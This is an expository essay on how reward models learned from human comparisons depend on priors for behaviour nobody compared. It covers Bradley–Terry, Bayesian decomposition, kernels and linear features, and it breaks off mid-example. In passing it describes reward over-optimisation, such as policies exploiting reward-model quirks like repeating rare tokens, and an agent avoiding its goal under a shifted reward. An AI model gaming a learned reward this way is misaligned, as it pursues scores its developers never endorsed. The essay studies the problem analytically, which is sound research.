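# How much learned values depend on the reward model's prior outside the region of human comparisons

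## Reward models, human comparisons and priors

A reward model is a function that gives each behaviour of an AI system a numerical score. The behaviour may be the path of a robot arm or a language model's answer to a question. Developers collect human judgements of some behaviours and use machine learning to fit the function to those judgements. They then use the scores to train the system towards behaviour that people like. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

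People can judge only a small part of what an AI system might do. The reward model still scores everything else, and those scores depend on assumptions about how the judged cases relate to the unjudged ones. In statistics, a prior is whatever favours some reward functions over others before anyone looks at the judgements. It may be an explicit probability distribution or a bias that comes from the model and how it is trained.

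### From comparisons to scores

Asking people for scores directly works badly. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, point out that people working with robots struggle to specify a reward function by hand, to steer a many-jointed arm through a good demonstration, and even to put a number on a demonstration they have watched. They can usually say which of two movements they prefer. Much the same is true of text. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, argues that judging text is far easier than generating it, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can choose between them even though neither is the correct answer.

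A human comparison yields at most one bit of information. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes this as an important limitation of learning from comparisons, since human answers cost money. Annotators who compare language-model answers sometimes also record how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert, almost every developer reduces that record to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, so the training data shows which answer was preferred but not by how much.

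To get from such records to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) is the score of behaviour a, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that a person will prefer a with probability 0.73. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

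Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. The usual reward model for text is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the internal representation at the end of the answer into one number. Some methods instead compute the score from the language model's own word probabilities.

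The Bradley–Terry formula is a fairly unsafe assumption. Lambert lists the ways in which human preferences violate the utility theory behind it: they drift during labelling, shift with framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that a single number cannot capture. Bıyık and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve instead of the sigmoid, which models human noise slightly differently. The choice of response formula affects compared pairs as well as uncompared ones. Dependence on the prior is a separate issue, and is easiest to see when the formula is held fixed.

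### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top-scoring one. Best-of-n selection does not change the language model. Lambert distinguishes it from rejection sampling, in which developers then train the language model on the top-scoring answers.

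Reinforcement learning does change the language model. Training raises the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression x is a prompt and y an answer. The policy π is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to each answer, and π_ref is the same for the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has drifted from the second, and β sets the price of drift. Most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, who also derives the policy that maximises the objective exactly:

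π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the exponential term determines how far the optimal policy shifts from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives an odd answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model scores that answer 5 points above all the others, which tie. The optimal policy gives the odd answer about 1.2% of the time with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5. Best-of-n selects the odd answer whenever it appears among the samples, which has a 1.6% chance of happening with 16 samples and a 63% chance with 1,000.

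If annotators saw only a few of the starting model's answers to each prompt, they almost certainly never compared this one, so its 5 points did not come from a judgement about it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general mechanism: selection pushes outputs towards regions where the learned score is high, whether or not people find those outputs acceptable. One of Lambert's examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because of a quirk in the reward model.

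Optimising too hard against a reward model raises the learned reward while real quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this over-optimisation as the regime in which more learned reward strictly means less true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023, and it appears under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Bai and colleagues had earlier split one set of preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. According to Lambert, gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. Both halves came from the same collection of human judgements, so the later gains reflected the particular fitted model and hardly reflected people's preferences.

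A reward model can also be wrong about ordinary answers, so not every such failure comes from behaviour that nobody compared. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a case with five possible outputs. One flawed score overrates two poor outputs that are rare at the start. Under flexible optimisation of this score, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. A second flawed score has its largest error on an output that is common from the start, and optimising it makes the true reward decline from the beginning.

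### Bayes' rule for reward functions

Bayes' rule separates what the comparisons contribute from what the prior contributes. With D for the comparisons and r for a candidate reward function, it reads:

p(r | D) ∝ p(D | r) · p(r)

The prior p(r) is the plausibility of each reward function r before any comparisons are observed. The likelihood p(D | r) is the probability of the recorded choices D if r were the true reward function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is a product of sigmoid terms, one for each comparison. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior p(r | D), the distribution over reward functions given the comparisons.

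Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions: r₁ scores answer a one point above answer b, and r₂ scores b one point above a. The prior favours r₂ by nine to one. Each time an annotator picks a, the odds shift towards r₁ by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so after five such choices in a row r₁ has a probability of 0.94. With an even prior it would be 0.99, so the prior now makes little difference. This happens because the candidates disagree about the pair that annotators judged. If they disagreed only about other pairs, their odds would stay where the prior set them.

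A prediction then averages over the posterior instead of relying on a single reward function. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) formulates this average for a related problem, scoring partial reasoning by its chance of reaching a correct answer. The exact average is generally intractable, so the method approximates it with a weighted sum over an ensemble of reward models, each representing one hypothesis.

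Few developers of neural reward models state p(r) explicitly. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Its method starts with a prior reward for a robot task, such as an engineer's rule of thumb, and uses comparisons only to learn a correction to add to it. Under a Gaussian prior, the most probable reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared size of the correction. In practice, the method drops this penalty and limits the correction to one point in either direction, which is itself a strong prior. If the prior reward is wrong by three points, more comparisons cannot correct it, and the method includes a rescaling step to guard against prior rewards with such a wide spread.

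### Gaussian processes and kernels

The standard way to write down a prior over functions is a Gaussian process, which gives the scores of any finite set of behaviours a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariances, fully determine this distribution. Researchers in preference learning commonly set the mean to zero, as *DT-PBO* (2025) notes, so the prior's assumptions are in the kernel. The kernel expresses how strongly one expects the scores of behaviours x and x′ to vary together, where x and x′ are lists of features such as speed and angle.

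A linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x · x′, assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the features. Under this assumption, if faster is better between 1 and 2 metres per second, then faster is also better at 20, by the same amount per unit of speed. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate a limit of this assumption with a mini-golf task in which a robot arm can hit a ball towards eight targets and each person values the targets differently. A weighted sum of shot speed and shot angle cannot express every such set of values without further features, such as the distance to each target, but a non-linear function can express them using speed and angle alone.

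Bıyık and colleagues use a variant of the squared-exponential kernel, whose ordinary form is k(x, x′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the two behaviours. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two behaviours can be while the score of one still helps predict the score of the other. The kernel assumes that neighbouring behaviours have similar scores and that the score varies very smoothly. The correlation between two behaviours' scores is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three, so a behaviour's score gives almost no information about the scores of distant behaviours. Bıyık and colleagues' variant fixes the score of one arbitrary behaviour at zero, because comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every score.

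The Matérn kernel also encodes the assumption that nearby points have similar values, but it has an extra parameter, ν, that controls roughness. With ν = 1/2 it becomes exp(−d/ℓ), and typical functions are continuous but jagged. The correlation is then 0.37 at one length scale and 0.05 at three, so it falls faster at first than under the squared-exponential kernel but stays higher at long distances. Larger values of ν give smoother functions, and as ν goes to infinity the kernel becomes the squared-exponential. Someone who knows only that similar behaviours should get similar scores has little reason to prefer either kernel, or any particular ℓ.

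With comparisons, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so Bıyık and colleagues approximate it with one centred on the most probable function.

### The prior that nobody writes down

Reward models for language are neural networks. Lambert observes that most of them have no regularisation beyond the comparison loss, which means their developers add no explicit term to favour some functions over others. They still have a prior, because many settings of a large network fit the comparisons equally well, and the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm and when training stops together determine which of these settings training produces.

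Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the implicit preference that a training algorithm imposes as one of the organising questions of deep learning theory, and illustrates it with arithmetic modulo 5, where numbers wrap round to zero after 4. The training data are the sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. One predictor stores them in a table and another computes the rule. Both may have zero error on these sums, but for 2 + 4, which is not among them, the rule gives 1 and the table gives nothing coherent.

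A reward model's starting weights come from a language model. According to Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, this is usually the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage of the pipeline. Developers most often train for a single pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting, which presumably preserves much of that starting point. The starting point acts as a prior because a different one may well produce different scores where there are no comparisons to constrain them. The term is slightly loose, since ordinary training returns one function rather than a distribution over functions.

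### The size of the dependence

Cao and colleagues provide two reward functions that illustrate this dependence. Both are for a simulated two-legged walker that should stay upright and move at 1 metre per second. The benchmark's own function multiplies a posture term by a speed term that stops growing at the target speed. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other function without access to the first. It adds the posture and speed terms and subtracts a penalty for exceeding the target speed. Either function would be a reasonable first guess, and both rank upright walkers below the target speed in the same order.

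Suppose two walkers are both upright and at full height, but one moves at 2 metres per second and the other stands still. The benchmark's function scores the moving walker 1 and the still one 1/6, which under Bradley–Terry is a 70% preference for the moving walker. GPT-5's function gives both half its maximum score, so it predicts 50%. Comparisons among slow walkers would do little to reveal this disagreement, because both functions would rank the same walkers higher.

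The general case needs one more term. The queried region is the set of behaviours that appear in the comparisons, together with those whose scores the comparisons fix under the stated model. Let c and d be two behaviours outside it. Under a given prior, the predicted preference is

P(c preferred to d | D) = the average of sigmoid(r(c) − r(d)) over the posterior p(r | D)

Two priors count as equally reasonable when both are consistent with what people know about the task beforehand and both explain the human comparisons about equally well. For two behaviours that humans never compared, how much does switching from one such prior to another change the probability that one behaviour is preferred to the other?

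## What comparisons settle and what they leave open

Comparisons can leave a score uncertain because annotators judged a pair too few times, or because none of their judgements bear on that score. More judgements of the same pairs fix only the first problem. Suppose annotators judge every pair on a fixed list without limit. The share of judgements that favour answer a over answer b then converges to P(a preferred to b), and the Bradley–Terry formula converts this share into a difference in scores. For example, a share of 88% corresponds to a difference of about 2. These differences are all we can learn about the reward function from the comparisons.

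### The queried region

Let F be the set of reward functions that the model allows. The comparisons settle r(c) − r(d), the difference in reward between behaviours c and d, if every function in F that matches the compared differences gives it the same value. An uncompared behaviour belongs to the queried region only if the comparisons settle the difference between its reward and that of a compared behaviour.

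If F contains every possible function, only chains of comparisons can settle anything further. When a scores 2 above b and b scores 1 above c, a must score 3 above c, even though nobody compared a with c. For a fixed list of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that maximum likelihood determines all the scores, up to one shared constant, if the comparison graph is strongly connected. The graph has an arrow from winner to loser for each recorded choice, and it is strongly connected if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. An item that never lost would break this condition, and its fitted score would grow without limit because nothing in the data would cap its lead.

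The same paper describes a case in which the chain of comparisons breaks. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their comparisons don't determine the difference in score between a poem and a piece of code, even though both kinds of answer are in the queried region.

Ordinary preference data has many such breaks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. No comparison then links answers to different prompts, and a new answer falls outside the region even if it differs from a compared answer by one comma. Reward models can extend the comparisons across these breaks because F is narrower than the set of all functions. Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar scores, so a preference for a over b carries over to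 answers that resemble b. Stronger assumptions about F make the queried region larger, so its size partly measures how much the developer has assumed.

Other kinds of human judgement have a similar limit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each answer an average score and a spread, which represents disagreement between people. Comparisons alone cannot determine both the average score and the spread. Adding two absolute judgements, each giving the probability that an answer's value exceeds a set threshold, determines them, but only for prompts and answers on the support of the data distribution.

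### How the posterior splits

Write r_Q for the scores of behaviour in the queried region and r_U for the scores of all other behaviour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded choices D depends on r_Q alone, so Bayes' rule gives

p(r_Q, r_U | D) ∝ p(D | r_Q) · p(r_Q) · p(r_U | r_Q)

The comparisons enter only through p(D | r_Q), which does not contain r_U. For any given r_Q, the distribution of r_U therefore stays at p(r_U | r_Q), as it was before anyone compared anything. Averaging over r_Q gives

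p(r_U | D) = ∫ p(r_U | r_Q) p(r_Q | D) dr_Q

More comparisons narrow p(r_Q | D) around the true scores r_Q*, apart from any constants that comparisons cannot reveal. The integral then approaches p(r_U | r_Q*). This is the prior's conditional distribution for r_U given those scores, so the prior still affects the inferred r_U even with unlimited comparisons inside the region.

In an example with two behaviours, a and c, annotators compare only a. Their comparisons with a reference behaviour that scores zero establish that r(a) = 2. The prior gives r(a) and r(c) a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, so after the comparisons r(c) has mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The estimate for c is 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44 if ρ = 0.9, and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.87 if ρ = −0.5.

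With ρ = 0, the estimate for c stays at its prior value of 0, give or take 1. A reward model can generalise only if its prior makes r_U depend on r_Q, and comparisons inside the region do not test that dependence.

The decomposition comes from statistics, where it applies to any model whose data depend on only some of the unknown quantities. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) illustrates it with a survey of HIV prevalence. Of 787 people who gave blood, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no recorded result. One neutral prior treats every possible share of positives among the 36 as equally likely, and the other results don't change that distribution. This prior gives a posterior mean of 9.1% for prevalence. A prior that assumes the same rate among missing and recorded results gives 7.0%. Testing more people would not bring the two estimates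 together if the same proportion of results went missing.

In econometrics, *Inference and decision for set identified parameters* separates such a prior into revisable knowledge, which data can update, and unrevisable knowledge, which data never update. For a reward model, these are p(r_Q) and p(r_U | r_Q). Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, trace a well-known disagreement between Bayesian and frequentist statistics to the unrevisable part. With unlimited data, a Bayesian who uses a single prior still reports one distribution for a quantity the data don't determine, while a frequentist reports all the values that fit the data.

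Comparisons can influence estimates outside the region. In the example with ρ = 0.9, they moved the estimate for c from 0 to 1.8, which is the 2 from the comparisons multiplied by the 0.9 from the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show more generally that data can be informative about unidentified quantities through a prior that connects them to identified ones.

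### When an open score matters

Reward functions with different scores often lead to the same behaviour. Adding a constant to every score, for example, doesn't change which answer is chosen. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, a developer can also add a different constant f(x) for each prompt x. Best-of-n selection still picks the same answer, and the optimal policy under the KL penalty stays the same because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the exponential term and Z(x), and cancels.

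These constants are harmless only for some uses. If a developer pools the answers to many prompts and keeps the thousand with the highest scores for further training, the constants f(x) help determine which prompts remain in the training data, and no human judgement supports that selection.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a formal test for whether ambiguity in the reward function matters for a given use. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates would fit even unlimited data equally well. The ambiguity does not matter for an application if all these candidates lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policy.

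They apply the test to tasks with many steps, in which each transition from one state to the next earns a reward and a trajectory's score is the discounted sum of those rewards. If people choose noisily, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and make unlimited comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments, their choices determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined, a freedom that Skalse and colleagues call a mask.

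If people instead compare only whole trajectories from a starting state, the mask grows to cover all unreachable transitions. Potential shaping becomes a second ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function with the same value at all starting states. These additions cancel along a trajectory except for one constant, so the best policy stays the same.

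A mask is harmless while the environment stays the same. But a robot might learn its reward in a simulator where one door is always locked. If that door opens in the real building, the reward for walking through it is whatever the learning algorithm happened to produce. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the new environment has very different reachable states, and that the learned reward then depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, or implicit prior.

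These theorems describe the best case, in which annotators compare everything, but real annotators see only a small sample of trajectories. If F is unrestricted, the mask then extends to every transition that appears in none of the compared trajectories, including many that the trained system can reach. The ambiguity is then no longer harmless, because a policy may seek out or avoid those transitions based on rewards that the comparisons did not determine.

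Comparisons can also leave open harmful differences between behaviours that people did compare. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this in three settings under the standard assumption that people compare segments of behaviour by their total reward.

Even error-free comparisons of results can fit two reward functions that call for opposite actions. For example, a safe action might earn 0, while a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. People rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the prize is worth 11 or 9, but the risky action is worth 0.5 on average in the first case and −0.5 in the second. If people's choices are noisy, how often they choose each result can in principle show how much more one is worth than the other. Under Bradley–Terry, though, people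 would pick the safe result over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it were worth 9, and few data sets are large enough to distinguish these rates.

Comparisons can also fail to settle the best behavior in tasks that can end early. An agent that loses 1 point per step hurries to its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, and the agent then does best by never arriving. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect this change because it adds the same amount to both totals. Knox and colleagues report that the standard method performed catastrophically in such tasks without a workaround, with both synthetic and human preferences. What remains open depends on which comparisons people make. Skalse and colleagues obtain their stronger result partly by allowing people to compare a single step with an empty trajectory,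 which reveals whether the step is worth more than nothing.

In the remaining setting, each segment is a single step, which is how the best-known applications to language models treat an answer. Such comparisons carry no information about the discount factor. A reward of 3 two steps from now is worth 2.43 today with a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.75 with a factor of 0.5, so the factor determines whether the agent should wait for it or take a reward of 1 immediately. Knox and colleagues propose a different model of human choice, based on how far each segment departs from optimal decisions, and prove that it identifies the optimal policies in all three settings.

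### The argument in premises

The decomposition supports a general argument about behaviour outside the queried region:

1. The probability of each recorded choice depends on the reward function only through the scores of the two behaviours compared.
2. Bayes' rule changes the odds between two reward functions only by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the recorded choices.
3. For any behaviour outside the queried region, F contains reward functions that agree on every compared score and disagree about that behaviour.
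4. Therefore, the odds between those functions stay where the prior set them, and the prior determines which score for that behaviour is more probable.

The premise about recorded choices holds for the Bradley–Terry model and any other formula that uses only the two scores. It fails if annotators also supply other information, such as written reasons or demonstrations, which could determine further scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that comparisons alone identify reward differences only on the support they cover. The survey also applies this limit to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

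Developers of neural reward models do not usually compute a posterior, but much the same argument applies. Two functions that agree on all the compared answers have the same training loss, so the implicit prior determines which one training produces.

The comparisons can also help select the prior, but only to a limited extent. In Gustafson's HIV survey, the data favour the prior with equal rates by a factor of 3.73, even though the recorded results cannot test that assumption, because the two priors also predict different numbers of missing results. With unlimited data, the odds between two priors converge to their starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the densities they assign to the true identified quantities. If two priors share the same p(r_Q) and differ only in p(r_U | r_Q), that ratio is 1 and the odds never change.

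The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that two physics theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability forever, which is irrelevant in practice because either one will do for prediction. But the relative probability of two reward functions that agree on all the comparisons and disagree elsewhere matters in practice, because a policy can act on the disagreement.

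A better learning algorithm does not solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent an inductive bias as a rule that picks one compatible reward function for each possible body of data. They prove that if an application can tolerate the ambiguity under one such rule, it can tolerate it under every such rule. If two possible true rewards produce the same data but require different actions, any rule returns the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one. A similar limit applies to the size of the error. If two compatible reward functions are a distance δ apart, then under any rule at least one of them is δ/2 or more from the learned reward.

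The theorem covers every reward function that might be true. Someone who knows that the true reward belongs to a smaller set can do better, since that set may contain only one function that fits the comparisons. Skalse and Abate find that most of their results still hold under such restrictions. But a restriction can make premise 3 false for a given behaviour, and linear reward models appear to do this for many behaviours.

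### Linear rewards and the span condition

A linear reward model computes r(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features and w is a list of weights. Once the comparisons have determined the weights, the model can score any behaviour that has features, however unusual, so no such behaviour seems to lie outside the region the comparisons cover.

This objection assumes that the comparisons determine all the weights. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that fitting a linear reward to comparisons is a logistic regression on feature differences, and that the comparisons identify only the directions of w that affect the compared differences. It follows by linear algebra that the comparisons settle r(c) − r(d) exactly when φ(c) − φ(d) is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences.

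The condition is sufficient because, when φ(c) − φ(d) is a weighted sum of the compared feature differences, r(c) − r(d) is the same weighted sum of the compared pairs' score differences, which the comparisons have already settled. It is also necessary, because if φ(c) − φ(d) lies outside the span, some direction u is orthogonal to every compared feature difference but not to φ(c) − φ(d). Adding a multiple of u to the weights then leaves the score difference of every compared pair unchanged, and choosing the multiple can set r(c) − r(d) to any value.

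Suppose answers have two features, thoroughness and politeness, with weights w₁ and w₂. In every compared pair, one answer is both more thorough and more polite than the other, by equal amounts. The feature differences are then all multiples of (1,1), and unlimited comparisons establish that w₁ + w₂ = d, where d is the gain in score per unit. If one answer is instead one unit more thorough and one unit less polite than the other, their scores differ by w₁ − w₂, which the comparisons alone do not determine.

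Suppose the weights are independent and normal under the prior, with means of 0 and variances v₁ and v₂. Given w₁ + w₂ = d, the difference w₁ − w₂ has mean d(v₁ − v₂)/(v₁ + v₂) and variance 4v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). The table shows the predictions for three priors, with d = 2 in the last column.

| Prior variances (thoroughness, politeness) | Predicted score difference | Probability of preferring the more thorough, less polite answer |
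|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 50% |
| (4, 1) | +0.6d | 69% |
| (1, 4) | −0.6d | 31% |

All three priors give the same predictions for any pair like those people compared, such as 88% for a difference of (1,1). The priors (4,1) and (1,4) also start with the same distribution for w₁ + w₂, a normal with variance 5, so every possible set of comparisons along (1,1) is equally probable under both and cannot change the odds between them. The prior (1,1) gives w₁ + w₂ a variance of 2. By Gustafson's limit, unlimited comparisons with d = 2 would shift even odds to only about 1.15 to 1 in favour of (4,1) over (1,1).

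Real reward models have far more features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. A data set needs at least 4,096 linearly independent feature differences to span 4,096 dimensions. Large preference data sets could meet this requirement and still vary very little in some directions. If compared pairs differ by a hundredth as much in one direction as in another, it takes roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons to determine the first direction's weight equally well, because the information from each comparison grows with the square of the difference. Developers also usually train the whole network, which changes the features as well as their weights.

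The span condition holds only relative to the chosen features. Suppose annotators compare the simulated two-legged walkers at speeds between 0 and 1 metre per second and prefer faster ones, with reward rising by 1 for each extra metre per second. A model whose only feature is speed s learns r(s) = s. A model whose only feature is the distance from a target speed of 1 learns r(s) = 1 − |s − 1|, which is the same function at all the compared speeds. For a walker at 2 metres per second against one at 1, the speed model predicts a 73% preference for the faster walker and the target model predicts 27%. The comparisons determine the single weight in each model, so they leave no uncertainty about this difference within either model. The prediction still depends on the prior, through the choice of features.

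### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. A similar preference for simplicity might select a single extension of the reward function beyond the comparisons, much as it would favour the rule over the table in Zhao's arithmetic example.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that favouring simple explanations is not enough, in general, to identify human preferences. They assume that an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. If the planner is unrestricted, any reward function fits the behaviour, because a planner can produce the observed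 actions whatever the reward is.

To add a preference for simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. They then construct three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person wants only to perform the observed actions, and the planner greedily picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
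- The person wants to avoid the observed actions, and the planner greedily picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can build each of these from any correct explanation by running the planner to get the behaviour and then wrapping the result, so their complexity is within a small constant of the minimum. We can also reverse the sign of the reward in the sensible explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of its reward, which leaves the behaviour the same and adds little length.

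These results leave open whether the sensible explanation is also close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is not. They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify a lot about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to derive a person's wants from behaviour.

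This part of the argument is weaker than the constructions. It shows that a sensible explanation is complex, but not that a shorter one would generate the same behaviour. If people do have goals and pursue them imperfectly, describing those goals and flaws might be the shortest way to explain their behaviour. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, but its practical importance depends on the size of the constant, because a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit favours even a ten-bit-shorter explanation by 1,024 to 1.

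Reward models trained on comparisons avoid most of this difficulty by assumption. The Bradley–Terry formula acts as a fixed planner, under which people tend to choose the behaviour with the higher score. If people tended to choose the lower score, the reward function −r would explain every comparison as well as r does, and more comparisons would not reveal the error. Developers rule this out before they collect data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative because it concerns what counts as approximately rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot determine.

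With the response formula fixed, simplicity may well choose between two extensions of the same reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems do not show otherwise. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the choice may too. Lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large, and they note that what counts as a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

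The prior odds between the two walker functions depend on the language used to describe them. A language with a short built-in command for "distance from target" might describe 1 − |s − 1| in ten fewer bits than s, and a language without it might do the reverse. The prior odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favor of 1 − |s − 1| under the first language and 1,024 to 1 in favor of s under the second. When theories make different predictions about the data, enough evidence outweighs any fixed difference in length. But both walker functions give every comparison among slow walkers the same probability, so those comparisons leave the odds unchanged.

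## How a kernel scores behaviour that was never compared

The walker examples compared one reward function with another. A Gaussian process covers infinitely many, and its kernel gives every behaviour a predicted score and a margin of error, even behaviours far from anything people have judged. Chu and Ghahramani showed how to fit such a process to comparisons in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005). Bıyık and colleagues applied this method to robot rewards in 2020 and added a rule for choosing which pairs to show people.

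### From prior to prediction

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the compared behaviours. Their scores have prior mean zero and covariance matrix K, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The likelihood comes from a simple picture of human error. Chu and Ghahramani suppose that normally distributed noise of variance σ² disturbs each of the two scores, and that the person then picks whichever comes out higher. This gives

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((r(a) − r(b)) / (√2 σ))

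where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

Researchers usually replace the exact posterior with its Laplace approximation, a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. The peak r̂ is the set of scores that minimises

S(r) = −Σ log Φ(zₘ) + ½ rᵀK⁻¹r

Here zₘ is the winner's score minus the loser's in comparison m, divided by √2 σ. The first term penalises scores that make the recorded choices improbable, and the second penalises scores that are improbable under the kernel. Chu and Ghahramani prove that the problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global. The approximate posterior has mean r̂ and covariance (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where W is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term at r̂. Bıyık and colleagues mention a more accurate alternative, expectation propagation, but prefer the Laplace approximation for its speed. The methods in *Local Preferential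 Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still use it, searching for preferred behaviour by following the slope and curvature of the approximate posterior.

The last step is to predict the score of a new behaviour x\*. Let k\* be the list of its covariances with the compared behaviours, k(x\*, x₁) to k(x\*, xₙ). Then

mean of r(x\*) = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ r̂

variance of r(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (I + WK)⁻¹ W k\*

The variance is its prior value, k(x\*, x\*), minus a second term that measures how much the comparisons reduce uncertainty about x\*. Both formulas depend on the new behaviour only through the kernel.

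At the peak, the formula for the mean reduces to one that is easier to read:

mean of r(x\*) = Σ wₘ [k(x\*, winnerₘ) − k(x\*, loserₘ)]

The weights wₘ are all positive, and they are larger for choices that the fitted scores explain poorly. An uncompared behaviour therefore scores well if its covariance with the winners exceeds its covariance with the losers. The kernel determines whether 3 metres per second counts as similar to 1 metre per second.

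### One datum and three kernels

Suppose behaviours lie on a line, and people have compared only behaviours 0 and 1, so often that we know r(1) − r(0) = 1 exactly. Is behaviour 3 better than behaviour 1?

With an exact datum, the posterior needs no approximation. It depends on three numbers, all of which come from the kernel:

V = k(1,1) + k(0,0) − 2k(1,0), the prior variance of r(1) − r(0)

U = k(3,3) + k(1,1) − 2k(3,1), the prior variance of r(3) − r(1)

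C = k(3,1) − k(3,0) − k(1,1) + k(1,0), the covariance of the two differences

Given the datum, r(3) − r(1) is normal with mean C/V and variance U − C²/V.

For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and variance 1, the correlation between two scores is 0.6065 at distance 1, 0.1353 at distance 2 and 0.0111 at distance 3. So V = 2(1 − 0.6065) = 0.787, U = 2(1 − 0.1353) = 1.729, and C = 0.1353 − 0.0111 − 1 + 0.6065 = −0.269. The predicted difference is −0.269/0.787 = −0.34. Its variance is 1.729 − 0.092 = 1.637 and its standard deviation is 1.28, so the probability that behaviour 3 is better is Φ(−0.34/1.28) = 0.39.

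A length scale of 3 raises the three correlations to 0.946, 0.801 and 0.607. Multiplying the kernel by a variance of 7.28 brings V back to 0.787. The third kernel is linear, so r(x) = wx, and V is also 0.787 when the weight w has a variance of 0.787.

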